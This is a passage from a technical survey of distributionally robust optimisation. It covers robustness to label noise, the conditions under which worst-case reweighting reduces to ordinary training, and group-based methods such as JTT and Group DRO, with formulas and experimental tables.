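| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

At ε = 0.02, half of the mislabelled examples remain, and the 50:50 classifier still has the best objective value. At ε = 0.10, trimming removes the whole minority along with the wrong labels. The good and neglectful classifiers then have the same risk, although the neglectful one misclassifies every minority example.

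Trimming can fail even with the correct ε if the minority's losses are higher than those of the mislabelled examples, which is plausible early in training. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 on minority examples. Each then has a loss of about 3.0, compared with 2.3 for the mislabelled ones. Trimming with ε = 0.04 removes 40 of the 60 minority examples and none of the mislabelled ones. About 65% of the tail is then mislabelled, so the next gradient step mostly fits the model to wrong labels.

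On CelebA, an average batch of 400 contains 3.4 blond men, and DORO drops two examples from each batch. If both were blond men, training would lose more than half of the smallest group. The rise in worst-group accuracy suggests this didn't happen often, but the experiments don't report which examples DORO discarded. Worst-group accuracy fell when ε was too large. Zhai and colleagues suggest the best ε, about 0.005 on CelebA, reflects the dataset's true noise level, but they found this value using group labels and didn't check the discarded photographs for wrong labels.

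Telling noise from a rare group requires information besides the loss. One option is to use an example's position relative to the rest of the data. Another is to limit the information in the adversary's weighting rule, since randomly flipped labels share no simple description.

### Outliers as points that lie far away

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, define corruption by distance. One distribution can be turned into another by moving probability, and each way of doing so has a total, found by multiplying each share of probability by the distance it moves and adding the results. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest such total. An adversary limited by Wasserstein distance can shift the data points themselves instead of only reweighting them, for instance by changing every measurement slightly.

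A few outliers can make this budget useless. If 1% of the points have moved by 1,000 units and the rest are exact, the Wasserstein distance between the clean and observed data can be as large as 10. A ball of radius 0.1, chosen to allow for small measurement errors, would not contain the clean distribution. Nietert and colleagues point out that such corruption can make the excess risk of ordinary Wasserstein DRO infinite in simple regression problems.

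Their solution is to ignore the share ε of the probability that contributes most to the transport cost:

$$W_p^{\epsilon}(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\mu':\,\|\mu'-\mu\|_{TV}\le\epsilon} W_p(\mu',\nu)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. With ε = 0.01, the distance in the example is 0. The learner then minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions ν that are within distance ρ of the observed data μ̃ and also belong to a class 𝒢 of plausible clean distributions:

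$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\nu\in\mathcal{G}:\;W_p^{\epsilon}(\tilde\mu,\nu)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_\nu[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

The class 𝒢 might contain the distributions whose covariance is at most the identity matrix. Without such a restriction, the adversary could place a fraction ε of the probability arbitrarily far away, making the worst case infinite if the loss is unbounded.

DORO assumes the most favourable explanation of the data, in which the examples with the highest losses are the outliers, whereas Nietert and colleagues guard against the least favourable distribution consistent with the data and with 𝒢. A point can have a high loss without being far from the others, so their method doesn't automatically discard a badly served group.

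The guarantee is also different. It bounds the excess *average* loss under the clean distribution, while DORO's concerns the worst case within that distribution. For a best model whose loss has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and for data in d dimensions with covariance at most the identity, the excess is at most of order

$$L\,\big(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\epsilon}\big)$$

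With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the outlier term √(dε) is 1. If the clean data have lighter, sub-Gaussian tails, it falls to about 0.1. When the loss depends on only a few linear combinations of the inputs, their number replaces d. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their risk bounds for p = 1 against the worst Lipschitz losses. Their analysis requires only the best model to be well behaved, and they criticise DORO's analysis for requiring a moment condition on every model.

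The method therefore solves the related problem of learning an accurate model from corrupted data, but it doesn't replace CVaR's protection of small groups. A mislabelled photograph may also look ordinary, so a distance that mostly compares images would not mark it as an outlier.

### Letting weight move only between neighbours

Distances between examples can also restrict a reweighting adversary. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (2022), Jiashuo Liu, Wu and colleagues connect each training example to its k nearest neighbours and let weight move only along these connections. An isolated example can therefore gain weight only through its neighbours, whereas in an f-divergence ball it can gain weight from anywhere in the data.

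The method is called GDRO, for geometric Wasserstein DRO. If p_i is the weight of example i and ℓ_i its loss, the weights change according to

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_{j\sim i} w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\ell_i-\ell_j) \;+\; \beta\sum_{j\sim i} w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\log p_j-\log p_i)$$

The sums run over the neighbours j of example i, w_ij is the strength of the connection between them, and κ_ij is the weight of whichever example probability flows from. The first sum moves weight from examples with lower losses to neighbours with higher losses. The second spreads the weight out again, and β controls how strongly. The algorithm follows this flow for a fixed number of steps and then updates the model with the resulting weights.

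A mislabelled example surrounded by correctly labelled ones still gains weight, but slowly. If it has five neighbours and all weights start equal, its weight can grow at most sixfold in the first step. In a minority region, many neighbouring examples have high losses, and weight that enters the region can spread through it.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a regression with 10,000 simulated points. A misleading feature rises with the target in the majority group (95% of the points) and falls as the target rises in the minority group (5%). They then added noise to the targets of only 20 points, shifting each by one standard deviation. The table shows the root-mean-square errors on the two training groups.

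| Method | Majority, clean | Minority, clean | Majority, 20 noisy points | Minority, 20 noisy points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.335 | 0.845 |
| Chi-square DRO | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.375 | 0.866 |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 0.370 | 0.713 | 0.393 | 0.879 |
| GDRO | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

Noise in 0.2% of the points eliminated the advantage that the two f-divergence methods had over ERM on the minority. GDRO kept most of its advantage, but its error on the majority was about 60% higher than ERM's.

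The results for classification are similar. In a simulation where a misleading attribute matches the label in 85% of training examples and never in the test data, flipping 4% of the training labels reduced the accuracy of chi-square DRO from 64.4% to 55.4% and that of GDRO from 76.7% to 70.3%. On coloured handwritten digits with 20% of labels flipped, GDRO reached a test accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 42.0% for chi-square DRO and 28.7% for Kullback–Leibler DRO. The Kullback–Leibler version reached 100% training accuracy, which suggests it memorised the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these results and say only that the variation was small.

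The method depends on the graph. With k = 5 or k = 20 neighbours, the minority's error in the clean regression was about 0.5, but with k = 100 it rose to 0.673, because the graph began to connect the two groups. If every example is a neighbour of every other and nothing limits how far the weights may move, GDRO becomes Kullback–Leibler DRO. Too few connections can also be a problem, because the flow equation never moves weight between disconnected parts of the graph. The adversary therefore could not increase the total weight of a minority that was completely separate from the other data.

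Geometry also helps only if the noise is scattered. If annotators mislabel every photograph of one species, those photographs are neighbours of each other and look like a minority group on the graph.

In *Geometry-Calibrated DRO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) develop the idea for regression. They argue that a probable root cause of DRO's pessimism is that it focuses too much on noisy samples, and they link this pessimism to low-confidence predictions and poor parameter estimates. Their method adds terms based on the geometry of the data to the DRO objective. They relate the resulting objective to the Helmholtz free energy, a quantity in physics that balances energy against entropy. In their experiments, the method performs better than conventional DRO methods.

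### Noisy preferences in language-model training

Wrong labels also occur in the data used to train language models on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, labelled with the one a person preferred. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and the margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response relative to the other. With a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127. If the annotator chose the wrong response by mistake, the same model has a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.127.

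Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduce a variant called Dr. DPO in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. They describe it as optimising against worst-case pairwise scenarios. A parameter β′ controls how much training relies on individual pairs. They report better generated text and higher response accuracy on preference data with and without added noise.

The phrase "worst-case" suggests more weight on high-loss pairs, which would also amplify wrong clicks. Control over the reliability of pairs suggests the opposite. Two objectives that differ only in their signs show how much depends on the direction:

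$$\beta'\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\beta'}\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\beta'\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]$$

The expression on the left is the worst-case loss when the adversary incurs a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the training distribution, and it weights each pair in proportion to exp(ℓ/β′). The expression on the right is the best-case loss under the same penalty, with weights proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′). Both approach the ordinary average loss as β′ grows.

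Suppose that 10% of the pairs have the wrong response marked as preferred, every margin is 2 or −2, and β′ = 1. The worst-case objective gives the wrong pairs 45% of the total weight, while the best-case objective gives them 1.5%. Both could be called distributionally robust, because both choose a distribution near the training data. Only the best-case objective protects against labelling mistakes, but it has the same weakness as DORO. If the 10% come from people who really do prefer the other response, their share of the weight also falls to 1.5%.

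## When worst-case training returns the ordinary classifier

Even when every label is correct, the adversary's reweighting may leave the learner with the same classifier that ERM would have found. This can happen with the zero-one loss, which counts every error as 1, so no error is worse than another. It can also happen when a network is large enough to fit all the training examples, because reweighting the examples cannot raise a loss that is zero on all of them.

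### Why the zero-one loss cancels the adversary

Let e be a classifier's error rate. For a threshold η between 0 and 1, only the errors exceed the threshold, each by 1 − η, so the threshold form of CVaR becomes

$$\eta + \frac{e}{\alpha}(1-\eta)$$

This is a straight line in η, so its minimum lies at one end. It equals e/α at η = 0 and 1 at η = 1, and thresholds outside this range give nothing smaller. This proves the formula used for the 1,000-person example:

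$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell_{0/1}) = \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{e}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

At α = 0.05, classifiers with error rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 20% have CVaRs of 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 1. When the error rate is below α, CVaR is the error rate divided by α, so it ranks classifiers as ERM does. Above α, all classifiers tie at 1. Zhai, Dan and colleagues conclude from this formula in *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) that the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR. If its error rate is below α, every classifier with a higher error rate has a higher CVaR.

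Theorem 1 of Hu and colleagues extends this to any f-divergence ball. If a classifier's worst-case loss is below 1, another classifier has a higher worst-case loss exactly when it has a higher error rate. If a classifier's worst-case loss is 1, every classifier with an equal or higher error rate also has a worst-case loss of 1. The theorem holds for both the training sample and the true distribution, and for any set of models.

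The proof rests on there being only two loss values. Since all errors have the same loss, the adversary gains nothing by weighting some more than others, and because f is convex, equal weights use up the least of its budget. It therefore needs one weight for all the errors and another for all the correct answers, and the worst-case loss depends on the classifier only through e. For chi-square DRO with radius ρ, the worst-case loss works out as

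$$e + \sqrt{2\rho\,e(1-e)} \quad\text{for } e \le \frac{1}{1+2\rho}$$

and 1 for larger e. With ρ = 0.5, an error rate of 5% gives 0.27 and one of 10% gives 0.40. With ρ = (1/α − 1)/2, the radius that covers the CVaR uncertainty set, the worst-case loss reaches 1 at e = α, just as CVaR does.

This matters for model selection even if training uses another loss. Hu and colleagues point out that choosing the regularisation strength by worst-case zero-one loss will pick the model with the lowest average error.

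### What a smooth training loss changes

Neural networks train on smooth losses, which take many values, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to training itself. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for this case.

Theorem 2 assumes that the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any prediction function. It also assumes that f is differentiable and that the loss is *classification-calibrated*, as the usual log loss is. Under the same ideal conditions, minimising the average of such a loss gives the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most likely label for every input. Under the theorem's assumptions, DRO also leads to the Bayes classifier of the training distribution, at least on the inputs to which the adversary gives weight. The objective doesn't determine the predictions on the remaining inputs, but some solution agrees with the Bayes classifier on every input.

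To see why, suppose the model predicts the less likely label for some input. This prediction can minimise the weighted loss only if the adversary has given that label extra weight. But the model's loss is higher on the other label, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by moving a little weight there. This would also make the weights more equal, so they would stay within the budget. The original weights were therefore not the worst case.

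Hu and colleagues need the derivative of f to compare the budgets, but CVaR's f doesn't have one everywhere, because its penalty is zero for weights up to 1/α and infinite above. For two labels, we can still prove part of the result without the derivative. If a model favours the less likely label, swapping its two predicted probabilities moves the higher loss to that label, which can't increase CVaR. Some optimal classifier therefore never favours the less likely label.

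The classifier from worst-case training may favour neither label, however. Suppose all inputs look the same and 90% have label 1. If the adversary can make both labels equally common, the prediction that minimises the worst-case log loss is 50:50, although the Bayes classifier always predicts label 1. Raising the rare label from 10% to 50% requires a weight of 5, which CVaR allows when α is at most 0.2. The same tie occurs in chi-square DRO once the radius reaches about 0.89, even though its f is differentiable. The proof of Theorem 2 doesn't cover such ties.

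Theorem 3 covers finite samples and limited models, including neural networks, with a single real-valued output ŷ. It uses the idea of a *steeper* loss. A loss is steeper than ℓ if

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{steep}}}{\partial \hat y} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}$$

for some non-negative function h that isn't constant and never decreases. In other words, the steeper loss multiplies the gradient of each example by a factor that grows with its loss. If m is the margin, meaning the output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), then the exponential loss e^(−m) is steeper than the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), with h(ℓ) = e^ℓ.

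By the theorem, every stationary point of f-divergence DRO (a point where the training gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. This holds because the adversary's weights never decrease as the loss rises, so they can serve as h. For CVaR, h is 0 below the threshold and 1/α above it, so the steeper loss is (ℓ − η)₊/α, as in the threshold formula.

If the original loss is convex and calibrated, the steeper loss is too, provided that h is positive for an undecided prediction. Hu and colleagues call this condition mild, and it always holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it can fail for CVaR. An undecided prediction has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If more than a share α of the training examples are misclassified, the threshold η is above this value, and some of the misclassified examples contribute no loss. The zero-one CVaR also reaches 1 at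 an error rate of α.

Under Theorem 3, DRO and ERM can still give different classifiers, because the steeper loss differs from the original one and depends on the solution that DRO has reached. Two calibrated losses agree when the learner can use any function and knows the distribution, but a linear classifier has to compromise between examples, and the compromise depends on the loss. The two methods did differ in Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers. On the blood dataset, training against the unconstrained adversary raised the ordinary error from 22.4% to 26.7% but lowered the error under a change of class proportions from 62.3% to 53.5%, although this second error varied widely between data splits.

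Regression is also different, because training and testing can use the same loss. A steeper loss may then provide real robustness, as measured by that loss, but it makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

### Spreading the errors with a random choice of model

Hu and colleagues respond to these results by restricting the adversary. Zhai and colleagues leave the CVaR adversary unchanged and let the classifier randomize its predictions.

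In their example, five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of the five are right on every data point. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If we instead pick one of the five at random for each prediction, half the points have an error probability of 0.2 and the other half have 0. The average error is still 10%, but the CVaR falls to 0.2, so no group of at least a tenth of the data has an expected error rate above 20%.

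A randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error e. Its expected losses lie between 0 and 1, so their CVaR cannot exceed 1 or e/α. Randomising helps only if the adversary chooses its weights before the random draw. If it could see which model had been drawn, it would put all the weight on that model's errors, and the worst-case loss would be 1 again.

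To build such a classifier, the paper adapts *boosting*, which trains a series of models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Its α-LPBoost algorithm works as follows:

1. Give all n training examples equal weight.
2. Train a model for low average error under the current weights.
3. Find new weights, none above 1/(αn), under which even the best model so far has as high an error as possible.
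4. Return to step 2 until there are T models.
5. On validation data, choose the probabilities of drawing each model so that the CVaR of the combination is as low as possible.

Steps 3 and 5 are linear programs, and on the same data they are duals of each other. The highest error the adversary can force on the best single model therefore equals the lowest CVaR that any mixture of the models can reach. If step 2 always achieves a weighted error of at most g, a slightly smoothed version of the algorithm reaches a training CVaR within any chosen distance of g, given enough models.

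α-AdaLPBoost is a version that needs less computation. Instead of step 3, it gives each example a weight that grows exponentially with the number of earlier models that misclassified it. These weights don't depend on α, so the same models can be used for every tail fraction, and only step 5 has to be repeated.

Zhai and colleagues tested this version on COMPAS, CelebA and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50 or 100 models per dataset. For small α, its test CVaR under zero-one loss was much lower than that of a single ERM model. For large α, step 5 put almost all the probability on the first model, which is ordinary ERM, so its results were nearly the same as ERM's. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, progress was slow after about 30 models, and training that many takes three to six times as long as ERM. The theory requires at least 500 models to get within 0.1 of the target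 on a dataset of 50,000 examples.

These results confirm that the equivalence doesn't hold for randomised classifiers, but lowering CVaR also lowered accuracy on the majority. Zhai and colleagues didn't measure worst-group loss, so it is unclear whether real groups benefited. They also warn that people could exploit a random classifier by trying repeatedly, for example by resubmitting a credit card application until one of the models approves it. Choosing among several models at random isn't always the best way to use them, either. In the five-model example, a majority vote would be right on every point.

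### Networks that fit every example

The adversary can have no effect even when the loss is smooth. Losses are non-negative, and CVaR lies between the average loss and 1/α times the average, so if one falls to zero, so does the other. A network that *interpolates* (fits every training example exactly) therefore minimises both the ERM and CVaR objectives.

Many models may interpolate the same data, so the weights could still influence which one training reaches. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that in several cases the weights have no such influence. Its results concern *generalised reweighting*, which covers any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the losses, with weights that may change at every step. ERM, CVaR and Group DRO are special cases.

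The simplest result is for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Take two examples, with inputs x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) and targets 1 and 2. Each gradient step adds some multiple of x₁ and some multiple of x₂ to the parameters, so a model that starts at zero always has the form (a, b, b). The only model of this form that fits both examples is (1, 1, 1). Other models, such as (1, 2, 0), also fit both, but no weighting of the examples can lead to them. Larger weights only make a or b approach 1 faster.

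The same argument works for any number of linearly independent inputs. If the training loss goes to zero, the final parameters depend on the starting point and the data but not on the example weights. This applies to CVaR too, if training brings the loss to zero. The theorem that guarantees this for a small enough step size requires each example's weight to converge to a positive value. The CVaR adversary gives most examples a weight of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

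Zhai and colleagues show that a very wide neural network trains much like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output at initialization. With the squared loss, the predictions after reweighted training and after ERM differ by at most order W^(−1/4), where W is the width of the layers. Making the network 16 times as wide halves this bound. The proof again assumes that the weights converge to positive values, so the result describes Group DRO better than CVaR.

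Classification with the logistic loss is slightly different, because the loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit, so only their direction can converge. Suppose a linear model is trained with example weights that all stay above some positive value. If the training loss goes to zero and the direction converges, it converges to that of the *max-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. That boundary is the same for every such weighting.

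The accompanying experiment fits a linear model with 784 parameters to only six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, Group DRO and fixed weights that balance the two digits all reached zero training loss and converged to the same parameters. The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test CVaR or a realistic network.

### Early stopping and strong regularisation

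The theory applies to training that continues until the losses vanish. Stopping early or penalising large parameter changes can keep the losses from vanishing, so that the example weights still affect the resulting classifier.

With a weak penalty, reweighting still has little effect. For wide networks with the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the regularised model's training loss is below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε, plus a term that vanishes as width grows. In the six-image experiment, the three methods still agreed with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10 they reached different parameters, but the training loss no longer went to zero. Regularisation therefore has to worsen the fit to the training data before reweighting can matter, and even then it may not help the worst group.

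Liu and colleagues provide evidence from real networks, tuning CVaR once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy was 62.0% when they tuned for average accuracy and 75.9% when they tuned for worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it was 36.1% and 64.4%. Across the methods they tested, tuning for average accuracy typically selected weaker regularisation and longer training, as the theory predicts. But they also tuned α, so the gap isn't due to regularisation and training time alone.

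Zhai and colleagues argue that early stopping isn't a general solution, because even with it these methods rarely beat ERM on benchmarks of real applications. Much of that evidence comes from domain generalisation, so it applies less to groups already present in the training data. Zhai returns to this analysis in the doctoral thesis *Contextures* (2025) and still holds that reweighting usually doesn't work as expected under distribution shift.

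One alternative is to use a loss that falls towards zero like a power of the margin instead of exponentially, as described in the 2022 paper. For linear classifiers, this makes the final direction depend on the weights. Another is to hold some data back. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that Group DRO can overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation. His method trains the network's features on one part of the data and retrains its final layer on another. The features haven't been fitted to the second part, so the losses on that part are less likely to be near zero when retraining begins.

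### Just Train Twice

JTT, the method of Liu and colleagues that gives extra weight to a first model's errors, depends on stopping that model before it fits the whole training set, which would leave no errors to collect. The first model trains for T epochs, and the training examples it then misclassifies form the error set. The final model trains with ERM on a dataset that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once, so λ = 1 gives ordinary ERM. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well with T between 40 and 60 epochs, and worst-group accuracy dropped when the first model trained for fewer or more epochs.

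A model stopped at this point has mostly learned the easy shortcut. In its error set on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land were about 16 times as common as in the training data, and landbirds on water about 7 times as common. Landbirds on land, the largest group, were only 0.02 times as common. The errors therefore identified the groups where the background is misleading, although the method used no group labels during training.

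The next table compares JTT with CVaR. The middle columns show how much of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO each method closed, calculated from the accuracies Liu and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Gap closed, CVaR | Gap closed, JTT | Average accuracy, CVaR | Average accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 18% | 75% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 41% | 81% | 82.5% | 88.0% |
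| MultiNLI | 1% | 48% | 82.0% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 25% | 95% | 92.5% | 91.1% |

JTT closed 75% of the gap on average, compared with about 21% for CVaR, but its average accuracy was lower than CVaR's on three of the four datasets. On CivilComments, balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well as Group DRO, so the result there is less impressive than it looks.

Keeping the error set fixed avoids the harm from frequent updates but doesn't protect JTT from interpolation. Its second stage is a form of generalised reweighting with constant positive weights. According to the theory, long, weakly regularised training with such weights will end up close to ERM. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

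JTT therefore needs group labels for tuning, though not many. It still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds when tuned with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), and 76.0% with a twentieth.

### How CVaR can match ERM and also do much worse

In the DORO experiments on CelebA, CVaR at α = 0.1 had a much lower average accuracy than ERM. The formula for the zero-one loss partly explains this apparent conflict with the claim that worst-case training returns the ordinary classifier. The ERM model has an error rate of 5.0% and therefore a zero-one CVaR of 0.50, while the CVaR-trained model has an error rate of 17.2% and a zero-one CVaR of 1. So ERM does better even on the worst-case measure. Theorem 1 and its CVaR counterpart allow this because they identify the classifier with the lowest worst-case zero-one loss but don't guarantee that training on the CVaR of the log loss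 will find it.

The model's error rate of 17.2% also exceeds α, the point above which some misclassified examples no longer contribute to the CVaR loss. If its training error was similar, the condition for the steeper loss to be calibrated did not hold, and there was little reason to expect an accurate classifier.

The interpolation results don't apply to this model either, unless it had fitted its training data almost perfectly. At α = 0.2, CVaR's average and worst-group accuracy were both within about 4 points of ERM's. On the same photographs, changing the tail fraction, and perhaps also the stopping point, turned a result close to ERM's into one that was 12 points worse on average but 12 points better in the worst group.

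## Restricting the adversary to known groups or to the inputs

An adversary that can weight every example separately tends to upweight noisy examples or produce the same classifier as ordinary training. The simplest restrictions tie the weights together by a rule chosen before training. The rule may require all examples in a group to share the same weight, or it may let the weights depend on the inputs but not the labels.

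### One weight for each category

Hu and colleagues assign each training example to a category z, such as its class, a subtype of its class, or the time and place where someone collected it. They assume a subpopulation shift, so only the proportions of the categories change, from p(z) to q(z). Every example in a category then has the same weight w(z) = q(z)/p(z). If R_z is the expected loss in category z, the game becomes

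$$\min_\theta \max_{w \ge 0} \sum_z p(z)\,w(z)\,R_z(\theta) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_z p(z)\,w(z) = 1,\;\; \sum_z p(z)\,f(w(z)) \le \rho$$

The paper calls the categories "latent", but the user has to supply them. For a chi-square ball that isn't too large, the worst-case loss has a simple form:

$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2}$$

This is the mean plus a multiple of a standard deviation, as in ordinary chi-square DRO, but the standard deviation is now between categories. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of them in the minority, with 120 errors in total. The loss is zero-one and ρ = 0.25.

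| Errors in the minority | Errors in the majority | Worst case, weights on individuals | Worst case, weights on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108 | 35% | 12% |
| 30 | 90 | 35% | 16% |
| 100 | 20 | 35% | 33% |

The unconstrained adversary again gives all three classifiers the same value, while the structured adversary ranks them by how unevenly their errors are distributed. The theorems that equate DRO with ERM therefore no longer apply under the structured adversary.

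If the Kullback–Leibler divergence is used to limit the adversary, each worst-case weight w(z) is proportional to exp(R_z/γ), and a binary search finds the γ at which the divergence reaches its limit. Finding the weights this way adds almost no computation to a training step.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in the 12 experiments where the unconstrained adversary had mostly done worse than ERM. Compared with ERM, the structured adversary lowered the error under group shift in 11 of them. It also raised the ordinary error in 11. Four of the results, in per cent, are:

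| Dataset and categories | Ordinary error, ERM | Ordinary error, structured | Error under group shift, ERM | Error under group shift, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, classes | 22.4 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 36.7 |
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 39.6 |
| Letter, subcategories | 17.5 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 43.0 |

The trade-off varies a lot between datasets. On Adult, ordinary error rose by 3.4 points and error under group shift fell by 11.3, while on Satimage ordinary error rose by 7 points with no improvement under group shift. The test also favours the method, because it used the same categories, divergence and radius as the training. It confirms that the method does what it was built to do, but doesn't show whether real data will shift along those categories.

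### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues remove the radius and let the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, so the objective is the largest group risk:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

CVaR over groups gives the same result when α is no larger than the smallest group's share. Even with an unlimited budget, the adversary can't assemble a contrived group, because each group's contents are fixed.

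Training alternates between the group weights q_g and the model:

1. Draw a group g at random, each with equal probability, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the parameters with θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

The weights build up over time. If one group's loss averages 0.5 more than another's and η_q = 0.1, then 100 draws from each group multiply the ratio of their weights by e⁵, or about 148. An earlier algorithm picked the groups with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that their own algorithm's error after T steps is at most of order m/√T for m groups, up to a logarithmic factor. Going from 4 groups to 64 therefore raises the bound about 16-fold, and bringing it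 back down takes about 256 times as many steps.

The main finding of the paper is that Group DRO needs much stronger regularisation than usual. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
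| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly, so the adversary had almost nothing left to reweight. The strong penalty on large parameters was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Early stopping limited training to one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty didn't help. Without these measures, Group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and only slightly better on MultiNLI, but it was already 17 points better on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that Group DRO needs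 such measures to beat ERM therefore doesn't hold for Waterbirds.

The regularised ERM models are a poor baseline because regularisation made most of them worse. With every method tuned for worst-group accuracy, ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, and Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. Drawing equally often from each group, with no adversary, gave 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8%. Balancing the groups therefore accounts for most of the gain on the two image datasets, but the gain on MultiNLI depends on the adversary.

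The model overfits small groups more than large ones, so small groups need more weight in training. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. To correct for this, the paper adds C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g training examples. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

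The groups don't have to be exactly right. One experiment on CelebA replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty.

But someone has to think of an attribute that is at least related to the problem. If people with glasses make up 5% of every listed group, they make up 5% of every mixture of those groups, so the adversary can't give them more weight. In general, the adversary can't raise a subgroup's share above its highest share in any one listed group.

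### Allowing the contents of a group to change

Group DRO also takes for granted that the training examples represent their group well, which is doubtful for 56 photographs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lets the adversary change the data within each group as well as the proportions:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g \beta_g Q_g \;:\; \beta_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g \beta_g = 1,\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \Big\}$$

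Bounding the Wasserstein distance W_∞ limits how far any piece of probability may move, whereas bounding the order-1 distance limits the total movement. The method measures the distance between two images using the features that the network computes just before its final layer. It treats examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so labels cannot change. The radius ε_g is proportional to 1/√n_g, which makes it nearly 8 times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

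In each training step, the algorithm shifts an example's features by at most ε_g in the direction that raises the loss, then makes a Group DRO update with the shifted features. This minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

To test the method, the researchers changed the smallest groups between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in the test set. In the third dataset, which contains coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the minority group's test digits by 90 degrees. The table shows worst-group accuracies in per cent.

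| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Hierarchical, original | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |
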